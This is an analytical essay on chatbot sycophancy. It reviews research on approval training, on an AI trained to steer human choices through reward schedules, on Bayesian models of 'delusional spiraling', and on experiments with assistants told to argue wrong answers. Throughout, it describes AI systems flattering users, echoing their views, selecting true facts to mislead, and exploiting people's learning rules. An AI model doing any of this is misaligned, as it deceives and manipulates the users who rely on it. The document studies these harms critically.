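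Among human writers, polish probably goes with accuracy because careful people check both their sentences and their facts. Confidence can be a good sign in a human adviser because advisers who are confident but wrong lose credibility when others find out, as they did in experiments by Sah and colleagues. Neither mechanism works the same way for a chatbot. It can write a false paragraph as smoothly as a true one, and it won't necessarily sound less confident because a user stops trusting one of its answers.

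Approval training instead rewards whichever replies raters prefer. Suppose raters compare two replies, and 40% of them can tell which is right and vote for it. The other 60% prefer the one that sounds surer, or choose at random if both sound equally sure. A right, confident reply then beats a wrong, confident one by 70 votes to 30, so the ratings favour accuracy when confidence is equal. But a wrong, confident reply beats a right, hesitant one by 60 to 40. If 80% of raters could check the answer, the hesitant reply would win by 80 to 20. If this account is right, confident errors should be most common on subjects where few raters can check the answer. Researchers could test this before measuring anyone's reliance, which would help answer the charge that "fit" is circular.

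The general problem is known as Goodhart's law. Once people make a measure a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. Computer scientists study a version of this problem called strategic classification, in which people change whatever a known decision rule is based on. If a lender favours applicants who hold few credit cards, applicants will cancel cards without becoming more likely to repay.

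Some cues are harder to fake than others because they are difficult to supply without the thing they stand for. For example, a student who studies because an exam counts also learns the subject. A chatbot can easily sound polished and confident, and agree with the user, without being right. It is harder to produce a program that runs, or a quotation that the user can find in the original document, without getting something right.

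A related idea, performative prediction, concerns predictions that change the outcomes used to judge them. For instance, a forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers onto other roads. A developer who keeps retraining a model on users' reactions may reach a stable point, where the newest model fits the reactions it produces. That model may still be inaccurate. It might agree with people who have come to expect agreement, and the problem would not show up in their ratings.

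Approval training pushes models toward sycophancy, but developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, which rewards accuracy directly. Only tests of real models can establish how sycophantic approval training makes them.

### A system trained to steer people's choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built an opponent that had learned from human behaviour, which the tournament lacked. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task, then trained a second system by trial and error to steer the network's choices. Finally, they tested the second system on new volunteers.

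In one task, people chose repeatedly between two squares and saw after each choice whether it had earned a reward. Before each choice, the system decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall, but 70% of the 157 volunteers' choices went to the square the system was promoting.

Simulations showed that the system put rewards on the promoted square early, until the person favoured it. Then it used up the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square and so unlikely to see them. Every outcome the volunteers saw was genuine, and preferring the square that had produced rewards more often was a sensible rule. They went wrong because the system controlled which outcomes they saw. Feedback can therefore mislead people even when all of it is true, which is a good reason to define accuracy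 feedback as information from outside the chatbot.

The steering also depended on knowledge of how people learn. A system trained on human data got simulated people to choose the promoted square 76% of the time, compared with only 58% for one trained against a standard learning algorithm.

In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The system controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and received no information about the person playing. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the timing was random. The effect is small, but it is relevant to approval training, which also fits a system to people in general before it interacts with any one of them.

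The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the volunteer received 20 units of money and could send some to the system. The amount sent tripled, and the system then chose what share to return. A version trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut its repayments later and returned nothing in the final round. Another version, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them. Both versions had learned from the same model of human behaviour, and they treated people differently because their goals differed. Dezfouli and colleagues stress that their method can also be used for cooperative goals.

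These were dull tasks with tiny stakes (a cent per reward in the first), and choosing a square is very different from judging medical advice. Developers also train chatbots to win approval, which differs from steering users towards a preselected decision. The experiments show that a system can learn to exploit a sensible rule, but not how often chatbots do so. *Attractor Inversion* (2026) later looked for ways to detect such steering by analysing smaller, more readable networks on the first two tasks. It found that the steering changes the overall pattern of a person's choices, not only individual turns, and proposed a method for auditing reward schedules.

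### What a chatbot's agreement is worth

Agreement between the user and the chatbot is the cue most vulnerable to adaptation. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a user picks the right one 60% of the time, a chatbot judging independently picks it 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 questions, both would be right on 48 and both wrong on 8. When they agree, their answer would therefore be right 48 times out of 56, or 86% of the time.

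Now suppose the chatbot echoes the user on a random half of the questions and judges the rest independently. On the 50 echoed questions, the user and the chatbot always agree, and they are right 30 times. On the other 50, they agree 28 times, and 24 of those shared answers are right. In total, they agree 78 times and are right in 54 of those cases, or 69%.

| Chatbot | Agreements per 100 questions | Shared answer is right | Chatbot is right when it disagrees |
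|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 56 | 86% | 73% |
| Echoes the user half the time | 78 | 69% | 73% |
| Always echoes the user | 100 | 60% | It never disagrees |

When the half-echoing chatbot disagrees with the user, it is right 73% of the time, the same as the independent one, because it can only disagree on questions where it made its own judgment. Changing your answer whenever the chatbot objects is therefore a good rule with either chatbot, though the half-echoing one objects half as often. The rule "if it agrees with me, I can be surer" fails when the chatbot simply echoes the user. Agreement from an independent chatbot raises the chance that the user is right from 60% to 86%, but agreement from one that always echoes leaves it at 60%. With the half-echoing chatbot, shared errors, which nothing in the conversation would expose, rise from 8 to 24.

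A user could notice that the chatbot agrees too often only by knowing how good their own judgment is. An independent chatbot would agree 77% of the time with a user who was right 95% of the time, so someone who overrates their own knowledge could take the half-echoing chatbot's 78% agreement rate as a sign that they are well informed.

The example assumes that the chatbot echoes users at random, which may not be true. Suppose the chatbot's own answers are right 95% of the time on half the questions and 65% on the other half, and it echoes the user only on the harder half. It is then right 93% of the time when it disagrees with the user and 74% when it agrees, so echoing does less damage when it replaces the chatbot's weakest judgments. If the chatbot mainly echoed users who sounded convinced, the result would depend on how often those users are right.

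The other assumption is that the person's errors and the chatbot's are unrelated. People and language models learn from many of the same sources and can pick up the same popular misconceptions. If they do, an answer they agree on is less than 86% likely to be right, even when the chatbot is honest.

Ecological rationality works quite well when a user asks a single question. It distinguishes a rule that still works from one that doesn't, and shows why. But the calculation uses a fixed rate of echoing and leaves out what happens when the user's next question depends on the last reply. Simulations of longer conversations are meant to capture that.

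### Whether people can learn cues that keep changing

In a stable environment, people can learn which cues and strategies work. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that chatbots make the information environment adaptive and changeable, so the conditions in which people developed their strategies may no longer hold. Several of these researchers work at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, so the challenge comes partly from inside the ecological rationality research programme.

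The paper argues that people's existing beliefs shape what they ask a chatbot. People hand mental work over to the chatbot and tend to trust the result, while the chatbot fits its replies to their preferences. The paper calls this mutual adjustment "entanglement." Over many conversations, people may ask a narrower range of questions and grow more confident without having learned anything new.

The paper's name for the result is drift, a gradual and often unnoticed move away from where the person started. Drift can affect beliefs, standards of evidence and behaviour, as when someone who once used a chatbot to explore political arguments begins to share its claims without checking them. Drift may even affect people who don't use chatbots. If one member of a family becomes very certain about politics, the others may stop expecting much evidence.

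Lopez-Lopez and colleagues don't think drift is always harmful, since repeated conversations can also help people learn. They also think accurate answers can cause drift, because fluent and personal replies may raise confidence more than the content justifies. The cue prediction doesn't cover this, because it concerns whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone could accept only true statements and still end up with a lopsided view because they stopped asking about the alternatives.

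I think the argument is weakest where it infers instability from adaptation. A chatbot that echoes its user half the time is highly adaptive, but it follows the same policy every day. A user who regularly found out which answers were right could learn to give little weight to its agreement and a good deal to its disagreement. People can relearn cues, as they did in the experiment where easy-to-read statements were consistently false. Instability comes from other sources, such as a model update that changes how often the chatbot agrees, or a memory that grows over months.

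Even in a stable environment, people need to see what a cue occurs with to learn what it predicts. Hertwig and colleagues describe an experiment by Christina Leuker and colleagues in which people set selling prices for gambles. Some participants saw large prizes paired with low probabilities, and others saw them paired with high probabilities. Nobody told them to look for a pattern, and they received no feedback on their decisions. Later, they chose between a sure sum and a gamble with an unknown chance of a prize. When the prize was large, those who had seen large prizes paired with high probabilities took the gamble about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for those who had seen the opposite pairing.

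People can therefore learn a statistical pattern without being taught it. But these participants saw the prize and its probability side by side, whereas chatbot users see how confident an answer sounds and often never find out whether it was right. Without that feedback, they would be unable to learn how well confidence predicts accuracy even if the chatbot never changed, so missing feedback could explain much of what Lopez-Lopez and colleagues attribute to a changing environment.

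Lopez-Lopez and colleagues present their claims as conjectures and leave measuring drift to future research. They propose habits that might counter it, such as asking for the strongest counterargument. They have not shown how common drift is or how large it becomes. Nor have they shown that chatbots cause it, since people also narrowed their questions and grew more confident when they used search engines and talked to friends. To separate these causes, researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks or months, with some using a chatbot that adapts to them and others using one that doesn't. They would also have to check the participants' beliefs against the facts, because growing more confident is not a problem when someone is learning.

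## Mathematical models of a user and an agreeable chatbot

On a single question, a chatbot that echoes its user makes agreement a weaker cue. In a long conversation the effect can build up, because each reply changes what the user believes, and those beliefs shape the next message. Two models from 2026 describe this loop for imaginary users who apply Bayes' theorem without error. Any false beliefs these users end up with must therefore come from their assumptions or from what the chatbot shows them.

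### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths model a user who is trying to discover a pattern. The user sees some evidence, settles on a hypothesis and tells the chatbot. Users name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, so someone who is 60% sure of hypothesis A names A 60% of the time. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and takes its next example from the world. A sycophantic one produces an example that would be typical if the guess were right. The user doesn't know this and treats the example as fresh evidence.

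For example, suppose 60% of examples are red and 40% blue if A is right, and the reverse if B is right. Take 100 users who are each 60% sure of A. Sixty of them name A, and the sycophantic bot shows 36 of these a red example and 24 a blue one. The other 40 name B, and the bot shows 16 of them a red example and 24 a blue one. So 52 users see red and 48 see blue. By Bayes' theorem, those who see red should be 36/52, or 69%, sure of A, and those who see blue should be 24/48, or 50%, sure, which leaves the average belief in A at 60%.

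The calculation never mentions whether A or B is true. The general version has the same gap:

average new belief in h = Σ q(d) × p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d), summed over all possible examples d

Here p(d) is how likely the user thinks example d is, and q(d) is how often the bot shows it. If the bot builds its examples from users' guesses, and users guess in proportion to their beliefs, then q(d) equals p(d) and the two cancel. The remaining p(d | h) terms add up to 1, which leaves p(h), the user's initial belief. If B is true, an unbiased bot shows red to only 40 users in 100, so q(d) no longer equals p(d), and the average belief in A falls to 57.7% after one example and keeps falling.

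Individual users, however, become nearly certain of one hypothesis. A user who names A and sticks with it keeps seeing examples typical of A. Each red example multiplies the odds on A by 1.5 and each blue one divides them by 1.5. The user's confidence in A rises from 60% to more than 99% once there have been 11 more reds than blues, which takes about 55 examples on average. Users who stick with B become just as sure of B, so 60 of the 100 users end up nearly certain of A and 40 nearly certain of B, and the average doesn't move. The same split appears if users choose a new hypothesis in each round according to their current beliefs.

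The result that the average belief does not change depends on how users choose which hypothesis to name. If all 100 users named their favourite, the bot would show 60 of them red, and the average belief in A would rise to 61.5% whether or not A was right. This would bring the group closer to the truth only if the first evidence happened to point to the right hypothesis. The bot's examples would still carry no information about the world.

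Batista and Griffiths connect this to an older finding about how people test their guesses. People tend to look for cases that should exist if they are right, and Klayman and Ha showed in 1987 that this strategy is close to the best way to gather information when what they are looking for is rare. It misleads people whose guess is a special case of the truth, because every test then seems to confirm the guess. The strategy's success thus depends on the environment, as ecological rationality holds. A chatbot that builds its examples from the guess makes the strategy fail much more widely, because it supplies confirming cases whether the guess is right or wrong.

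### One hundred rounds of conversation

Kartik Chandra, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modelled a longer exchange in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). The trade publication PPC Land sets out their method and settings in detail. The user is unsure about a yes/no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. In the simulations, "safe" is always the truth. Each round has four steps:

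1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to current belief.
2. The bot privately collects two facts that bear on the question.
3. The bot reports one fact. With a probability called the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' theorem, and the next round begins.

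A fact favours safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous, so on average two facts in five support the false answer. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user's belief in the false answer ever passed 99%.

The "naive" user treats every reply as an impartial report. Each fact that supports the false answer multiplies this user's odds on it by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5. Eleven net confirmations raise the odds from 1 to 86, just short of the threshold. Twelve raise them to 130, or a belief of 99.2%.

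An impartial bot seldom makes a user nearly certain of the false answer. On average, it presents three facts that favour the truth for every two that oppose it, so the chance that the favourable facts ever fall 12 behind is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. A bot that always flatters can make a user nearly certain of the false answer in 12 rounds. The user's first opinion is equally likely to be right or wrong. After one confirmation the user is 60% sure of it and so has a 60% chance of repeating it. This chance rises to 69% after two confirmations and 77% after three. Multiplying these chances over the 12 rounds shows that about 19% of users would become nearly certain without ever changing their minds, half of them in the wrong direction. Most of the rest change their minds at least once before becoming nearly certain. In the simulations, the always-flattering bot made half of all users more than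 99% sure of the false answer.

The rate of false certainty was already significantly above the impartial baseline when the bot flattered in one round out of ten. Chandra and colleagues also tried a bot that made things up equally often but at random, regardless of what the user had said. Users fell into false certainty with that bot too, but significantly less often at every fabrication rate tested. This comparison bears directly on the dependence prediction, because the two bots differ only in whether their fabrications follow the user's view.

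### A bot that may state only true facts

An obvious remedy is to stop the bot from inventing facts. Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot that had to report one of its two true facts but could choose which. They meant it to represent chatbots that look up and cite sources but still answer in ways that please the user.

When the user voices the false opinion, this bot can support it if at least one of the two facts favours it. The chance of that is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, compared with 40% for a bot that picks a fact at random. When the user voices the true opinion, this bot can support it 84% of the time, compared with 60% for the random bot. A user who is evenly divided voices each opinion half the time, and so hears a fact favouring the truth in (84% + 36%)/2, or 60%, of rounds. The rate is the same with the random bot, so selection does no harm on average at the start of a conversation.

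If a user's belief in the truth falls below about 29%, most of the true facts they hear will point away from it. A user who starts at 50% gets there after hearing three more misleading facts than helpful ones. With these settings, a naive user has about a 15% chance of ever becoming more than 99% confident in the false answer if the bot always selects which true facts to present, and a slightly lower chance of doing so within 100 rounds. The chance is 50% with a bot that can invent facts, while 15% is nearly twenty times the rate with an impartial bot. Chandra and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations: requiring true statements substantially lowered the rate of false certainty, but it stayed significantly above the baseline even when the bot flattered the user only a tenth of the time.

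### Users who know that the bot may flatter

The "informed" user knows how a flattering bot works but not how often it flatters. This user first considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, then learns about the rate and the question together.

An informed user who knows how often a chatbot flatters can easily calculate how much to discount its agreement. Suppose the bot can invent facts and flatters half the time, and the user says that vaccines are dangerous. The bot will agree in 80% of rounds if they are dangerous and in 70% if they are safe. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that they are dangerous by only 8/7, or about 1.14, and the user would need 35 net agreements instead of 12 to pass 99%. An objection still counts in full, as it did with the half-echoing chatbot, because the bot objects in 30% of rounds if vaccines are safe and 20% if they are dangerous, a ratio of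 1.5.

The table summarises how often each kind of user passed 99% in the false answer. The baseline is the rate with an impartial bot.

| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Bot may invent facts | Above baseline at every sycophancy rate from 0.1; reaches 50% at a rate of 1 | No more than about 1.5%; above baseline at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, declining from 0.6 |
| Bot states only true facts | Much lower, but above baseline from 0.1 | No more than about 1.5%; above baseline from 0.2 |

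Informed users best avoided false certainty when the bot flattered so often that they noticed. They did worse with the truthful bot than with the inventing one, probably because selected true facts show fewer signs of flattery. Bots that invented at random were an exception. At rates of 0.8 and above, they misled informed users more than sycophantic bots did, because random inventions have no link to the user's opinion for the user to notice.

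However, these users did not learn the truth when they concluded that the bot was unreliable. They discounted its replies and stayed near 50%, so a user who asked whether vaccines are safe would still not know. Ecological rationality predicts this result when users have a warning but no better cue.

### Why informed users are rarely certain and wrong

Chandra and colleagues stress that informed users remain vulnerable. That is correct, but there is a strict limit on how vulnerable they can be.

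In 19,800 hypothetical conversations, an informed user considers a claim that is true in half of them, and the bot's sycophancy rate varies across them just as the user expects. Because the user's picture of the bot is right on average, the user's confidence is too, so claims the user believes with at least 99% confidence are true at least 99% of the time. For every conversation in which the user becomes that sure of a false claim, there must therefore be at least 99 in which the user becomes that sure of a true one. Only 9,900 conversations involve a true claim, so the user can become that sure of a false claim in at most 100 of the other 9,900. That limit is about 1.01%, however long the conversations last and however skillfully the bot chooses its replies.

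The published figures fit this limit. According to PPC Land, the chart's axis stops at 0.015 for informed users and at 0.6 for naive users. The share of informed users misled can exceed 1.01% at some sycophancy rates but must then be lower at others, because the limit applies to the average over all the rates the user considered possible. An impartial bot misleads about 0.8% of naive users by chance. With 10,000 conversations per setting, a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point from that figure would be statistically significant, so "significantly above baseline" can describe a very small effect.

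Chandra and colleagues answer that small rates matter when a billion people use chatbots, and they quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said that 0.1% of a billion is a million people. But the relevant number is how many more people chatbots mislead than honest but noisy evidence would, since a library would also mislead some readers.

The limit also rises in proportion to the user's starting odds on the false claim, so someone who starts out 80% sure of it can reach 99% in up to 4 cases in 99. The limit no longer holds if the user is wrong about how the bot behaves. Naive users reason as well as informed ones but assume the bot is never sycophantic, and up to half of them become certain of something false.

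That comparison makes the models good evidence against the view that people go wrong mainly because they don't think hard enough. The user in the models already draws every valid conclusion from the chatbot's replies, so thinking more about them can't help. The models partly support the other rival explanation, that people make a wrong assumption about how the evidence was selected. Correcting that assumption removed most of the false certainty but did not supply the missing knowledge. The user can't look anything up in either model, so neither tests the kind of effort that might help.

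### How much the idealised user tells us about real ones

Chandra and colleagues argue that if a perfect reasoner can fall into a spiral, real people should be expected to do worse. This doesn't follow, because the naive user combines perfect logic with complete trust, and perfect logic makes misplaced trust more dangerous. Ignoring information can protect a person when the information is slanted. Someone who paid less attention and let each reply multiply the odds by 1.1 instead of 1.5 would need 49 net confirmations to pass 99% confidence. Someone who stopped reading after one reply would remain at 60%.

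Informed users in the model can also detect flattery because they voice both opinions and see the bot agree with each. Real users may lack this advantage. Someone who always argues the same side can't tell a flatterer from an honest adviser who shares that view. The simulated user has the same problem as they become more certain, since a user who is 95% sure voices the other opinion only once in 20 rounds.

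A simple rule would deal with this. The user argues each side equally often, ignores every agreement and counts only the objections. If the bot can invent facts and flatters half the time, 50 rounds on each side should produce about 15 objections to the false opinion and 10 to the true one. At a sycophancy rate of 0.8 the numbers drop to 6 and 4, but the ratio is still three to two, so the user doesn't need to know the rate. Chance could easily reverse the order of such small numbers, though, so at high rates a user would need far more than 100 rounds. With the truthful but selective bot the ratio is even better. Among these bots, the rule fails only with one that always flatters and can invent facts, because it never objects. The rule would also fail with a chatbot that remembered which side the user really favoured. Chandra and colleagues didn't simulate users who follow this kind of rule,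 so their results don't show that simple rules do badly with a flattering chatbot.

Another weakness is that Chandra and colleagues chose the simulation's settings arbitrarily within a plausible range, though they report that other choices change the rates but not the order of the conditions. For real sycophancy rates, they cite a study by Fanous and colleagues that put current models between 50% and 70%. Batista and Griffiths cite the same study for an overall figure of 58.2%, but also report that models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed in only 14.7% of cases. Naive users fare very differently in a simulation at 0.6 than in one at 0.1 or 0.2, and it isn't obvious which of the two measurements corresponds to the simulated rate. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* identifies the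 distance from real conditions as the main caveat, and notes that how often such spirals occur among real users is still an open question.

### Later models

The most direct reply comes from Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, who complain that the earlier work explained how users tip into delusion with informal arguments and case studies. They describe belief as a quantity H, the logarithm of the odds on the false view, that changes continuously. In the simplest version, where the user has no prior leaning, it follows

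dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

The first term pushes the user further in whatever direction they already lean. Its strength, a, is the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery. The second term pulls the user back toward uncertainty, with a strength set by r. If a is below 2r, every belief drifts back to uncertainty. If a is above 2r, uncertainty becomes unstable and the user settles on one side or the other.

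Passing the threshold does not by itself make the user nearly certain. When r is 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. The user settles at a belief of about 74% when a is 1.2, and about 90% when a is 2. To hold a belief at 99%, the mark that Chandra and colleagues used, a would have to be nearly 11. Nobody has measured the value of a for a real person, and doing so would be hard because a depends on a quantity as vague as love of flattery.

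The two teams also mean different things by an informed user. Ghosh and colleagues' informed user is almost unaffected by flattery, which makes *a* close to zero and removes the feedback. Chandra and colleagues' informed user knows about flattery but still has to work out which replies to believe. Only trials with people can show whether a warning turns a real person into either kind of user.

Ghosh and colleagues add that strong and authentic outside evidence can reverse a false belief in their model. They also suggest that undecided users test the chatbot by starting several separate conversations, leaning slightly one way or the other in each, and seeing whether it offers conflicting evidence. This test resembles the rule of arguing both sides, with the advantage that separate conversations give the chatbot less history to adapt to.

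In a second paper, *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) put these users in a social network. The simulated group stayed deluded without help, but recovered when a few well-connected "teachers" moved steadily toward the truth and pulled their neighbours along. For a fixed budget, teachers who started out mistaken did the most good when they were few and learned fast. But the model assumes that teachers find the truth and ignore everyone around them, so it is more informative about how a correction spreads than about how anyone arrives at one. The same paper summarises a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more or less sycophantic depending on how satisfied the user is. In that model, spirals develop faster, and sycophancy can emerge without anyone building it in.

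### Simple trust rules and the cost of checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who follow simple rules. Some always adopt an AI system and some never do. Others copy the tit-for-tat rule from game theory, continuing after a good outcome and stopping after a bad one. They have to check every time, and each check lowers their payoff. Users with a more relaxed version of the rule check until they have seen three good outcomes in a row, then check only one time in four. Over ten rounds with a safe system, they make fewer than five checks on average instead of ten. Users with a distrustful version check less after a run of bad outcomes. Developers choose between safe systems and cheaper unsafe ones, and both users and developers drift toward strategies with higher payoffs.

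The result depended heavily on how much payoff users lost by checking. In one set of simulations, using a safe system was worth 4 units. When checks subtracted little from that, the distrustful rule spread and developers switched to safe systems. At 0.5 units per check, the population cycled between vigilance and blind trust, and safety rose and fell in response. At 1 unit, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and most users eventually stopped using the technology. Simple rules can therefore do well against an opponent that adapts, provided that users lose little by getting feedback on accuracy. However, the simulations model developers choosing how safe to make a product, not replies that change with each user's opinion.

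*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) also makes checking the central decision, but its users weigh benefits and drawbacks. In each round, 400 simulated users either solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They learn how good the AI is only by verifying, since accepting an answer unchecked gives a weaker and overly favourable impression. Biswas scored over-reliance by how often users accepted answers unchecked and how wrong those answers were. When users learned from one another's experiences, their opinions converged but the score stayed at about 0.30. When seeing others accept answers made it more attractive to do the same, the score rose to about 0.51. Other people's behaviour can therefore make an individual's rule for accepting answers less accurate, even though the AI hasn't changed.

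Biswas's work is also a reason for caution about tipping points. A simplified version of the model predicted that, under two conditions, a population could get stuck in either a careful or a careless state. The full simulation met one of these conditions, but the population never got stuck, because users differed from one another and their circumstances kept changing. Among real people, the same variation might blur the sharp threshold in Ghosh and colleagues' equations.

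### What the simulations leave out

Some researchers have replaced the ideal reasoner with a language model that plays the user. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) reports 300 such conversations, each beginning with a user who had noticed that colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch. The user's and the chatbot's paranoia each predicted the other's in the next message. But these simulated users showed confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, so their growing suspicion isn't surprising. The two Bayesian models are more informative here because their users can go wrong without these biases.

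Real conversations suggest that the Bayesian models also omit an important influence on the chatbot, its own earlier messages. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. The model fitted much better when each side could influence the other than when the chatbot had no influence on the person. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This influence roughly tripled, on average, the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion. A delusional message from the user had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn, while the chatbot's influence on itself took two and a half turns to halve.

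Most of these people came from a support group for those who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the sample can't show how common such conversations are. The analysis also relies on the order of messages, and an unmeasured cause could have influenced both the users' and the chatbots' messages. Still, the chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model responds only to the opinion the user has just stated. If the user changes their mind, it immediately agrees with the new opinion. A chatbot that sticks to its earlier claims would keep defending the false view after the user had begun to doubt it.

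## Experiments with assistants whose accuracy is fixed

A person who wrongly trusts an adaptive chatbot may have misjudged the answer or may not have noticed that it followed their own view. Researchers can study the first error separately by setting in advance how often an assistant will be right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did this in four experiments. The experiments test the cue and feedback predictions, but not the dependence prediction.

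### Five conversations with an assistant

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth or a billiard ball would be smoother if they were the same size. The undergraduates in the first experiment got 49% right, about the score expected from guessing.

Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers counted how many students switched to its answer.

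In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. Their last question was one they had felt unsure about, and random guessing would have led about 40% of them to switch answers. On that question, 95% switched if the assistant had been right every time, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never learned the right answers. The corresponding rates were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the assistant's accuracy in the four earlier conversations made little difference to how often students switched.

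The third experiment was a harder test. Jones and colleagues randomly chose which of 420 students would learn the right answers. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Some students had conversations, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. The table shows how often students in the three experiments adopted the assistant's answer to the last question.

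| Student's view of the last question | Form of advice | Assistant's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Conversation | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Conversation | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure | Conversation | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Sure and correct | Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Sure and correct | Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
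| Sure and correct | One-line hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| Sure and correct | One-line hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

This is strong support for the feedback prediction. Students who learned the answers followed the reliable assistant far more than the unreliable one, and students who didn't learn them made no such distinction. (The gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance.)

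But feedback didn't make the students right more often on the last question. In the third experiment, it made those with the reliable assistant more likely to give up a correct answer (67% did so with feedback, compared with 38% without it). I think deferring to the assistant was still a sensible rule, because these students had seen it prove right four times out of four, including twice when it contradicted an answer they felt sure of. Their own certainty was also a poor guide, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The rule failed because the experimenters changed the assistant's behaviour on the last question.

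The same numbers complicate one of the paper's conclusions, that trust in language models starts high and people lose it rather than gain it. Trust did start high, but students who saw the assistant succeed followed it much more than those who never learned whether it was right, so feedback can also increase trust.

The assistant that was right half the time is the best test of the cue prediction. On a question with two options, a user can always answer correctly by doing the opposite of what an always-wrong assistant recommends. An assistant that is right half the time has a cue validity of .5, so its advice is uninformative. Yet students who had watched it fail twice in four attempts adopted its answer 80% of the time. This barely reduced their accuracy, because their own answers to these questions were no better than chance, but they became more certain. Across all three groups in the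 first experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

### One-line hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of students and hints persuaded 17%. The assistant's record mattered in both cases, and about equally on the measure that Jones and colleagues had chosen in advance. The simplest explanation is that students learned how good a cue the assistant's answer was, as they would with any other cue, and that the arguments were also somewhat persuasive in themselves. On a secondary measure, the change in confidence, the record made about twice as much difference in conversations as with hints (37 percentage points against 18), but the difference between these two effects was barely significant.

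The fourth experiment is harder to explain in this way. Adults recruited online received advice either from GPT-5 or from another participant whom the researchers told to argue for a particular answer. Everyone who received advice learned the right answers. GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of all conversations, and the human advisers did so in 65%. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

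A perfect record is an equally valid cue whether a person or a machine holds it, so people must have considered more than the number of successes. They may have expected a machine to be more consistent than a person, or the human advisers may have undermined their own records, since many had to defend answers they didn't understand. One supported a true claim by explaining that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity." People may reasonably doubt an adviser who gives the right answer for a silly reason. The comparison was therefore between a machine with broad knowledge and amateurs, and a doctor or an engineer might have done much better.

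### When the truth was easier to defend

People could still protect themselves without feedback if false claims were harder to argue for. In the opening conversations of the first two experiments, which covered questions that students felt sure about, the assistant won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. By the last question, which students felt unsure about, the advantage of being right had disappeared.

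Confidence explains most of the difference. Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments and estimated that true claims had an advantage of about one percentage point among people who were 50% sure of their own answer, and about 17 points among people who were 90% sure. Most of that increase came from people who were already right. Their estimated chance of being talked out of a correct answer fell from 82% when they were 50% sure to 60% when they were 90% sure. Confidence made much less difference for people who were wrong.

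They also needed to hear an argument. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, the assistant won 81% of early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. One-line hints won 25% when right and 32% when wrong, so correct hints had no advantage. A knowledgeable listener may catch a mistake in an argument for a false answer, but a bare answer contains no reasoning to check. Another possible explanation is that the model argues better for whatever it would have said anyway. It conceded in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a false position, but in only one of the 1,467 where it defended the truth.

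Students who resisted a false claim didn't come to distrust the assistant. In the second experiment, students rated the assistant that was always wrong as mistaken more often than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but then followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, a user can notice several errors and still trust the next reply as much as before.

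### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if people get prompt and accurate feedback on cases like those they will face later. In a "wicked" one, feedback is missing, late or misleading. Hogarth's best-known example is a doctor in the early twentieth century who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor's unwashed hands spread the disease.

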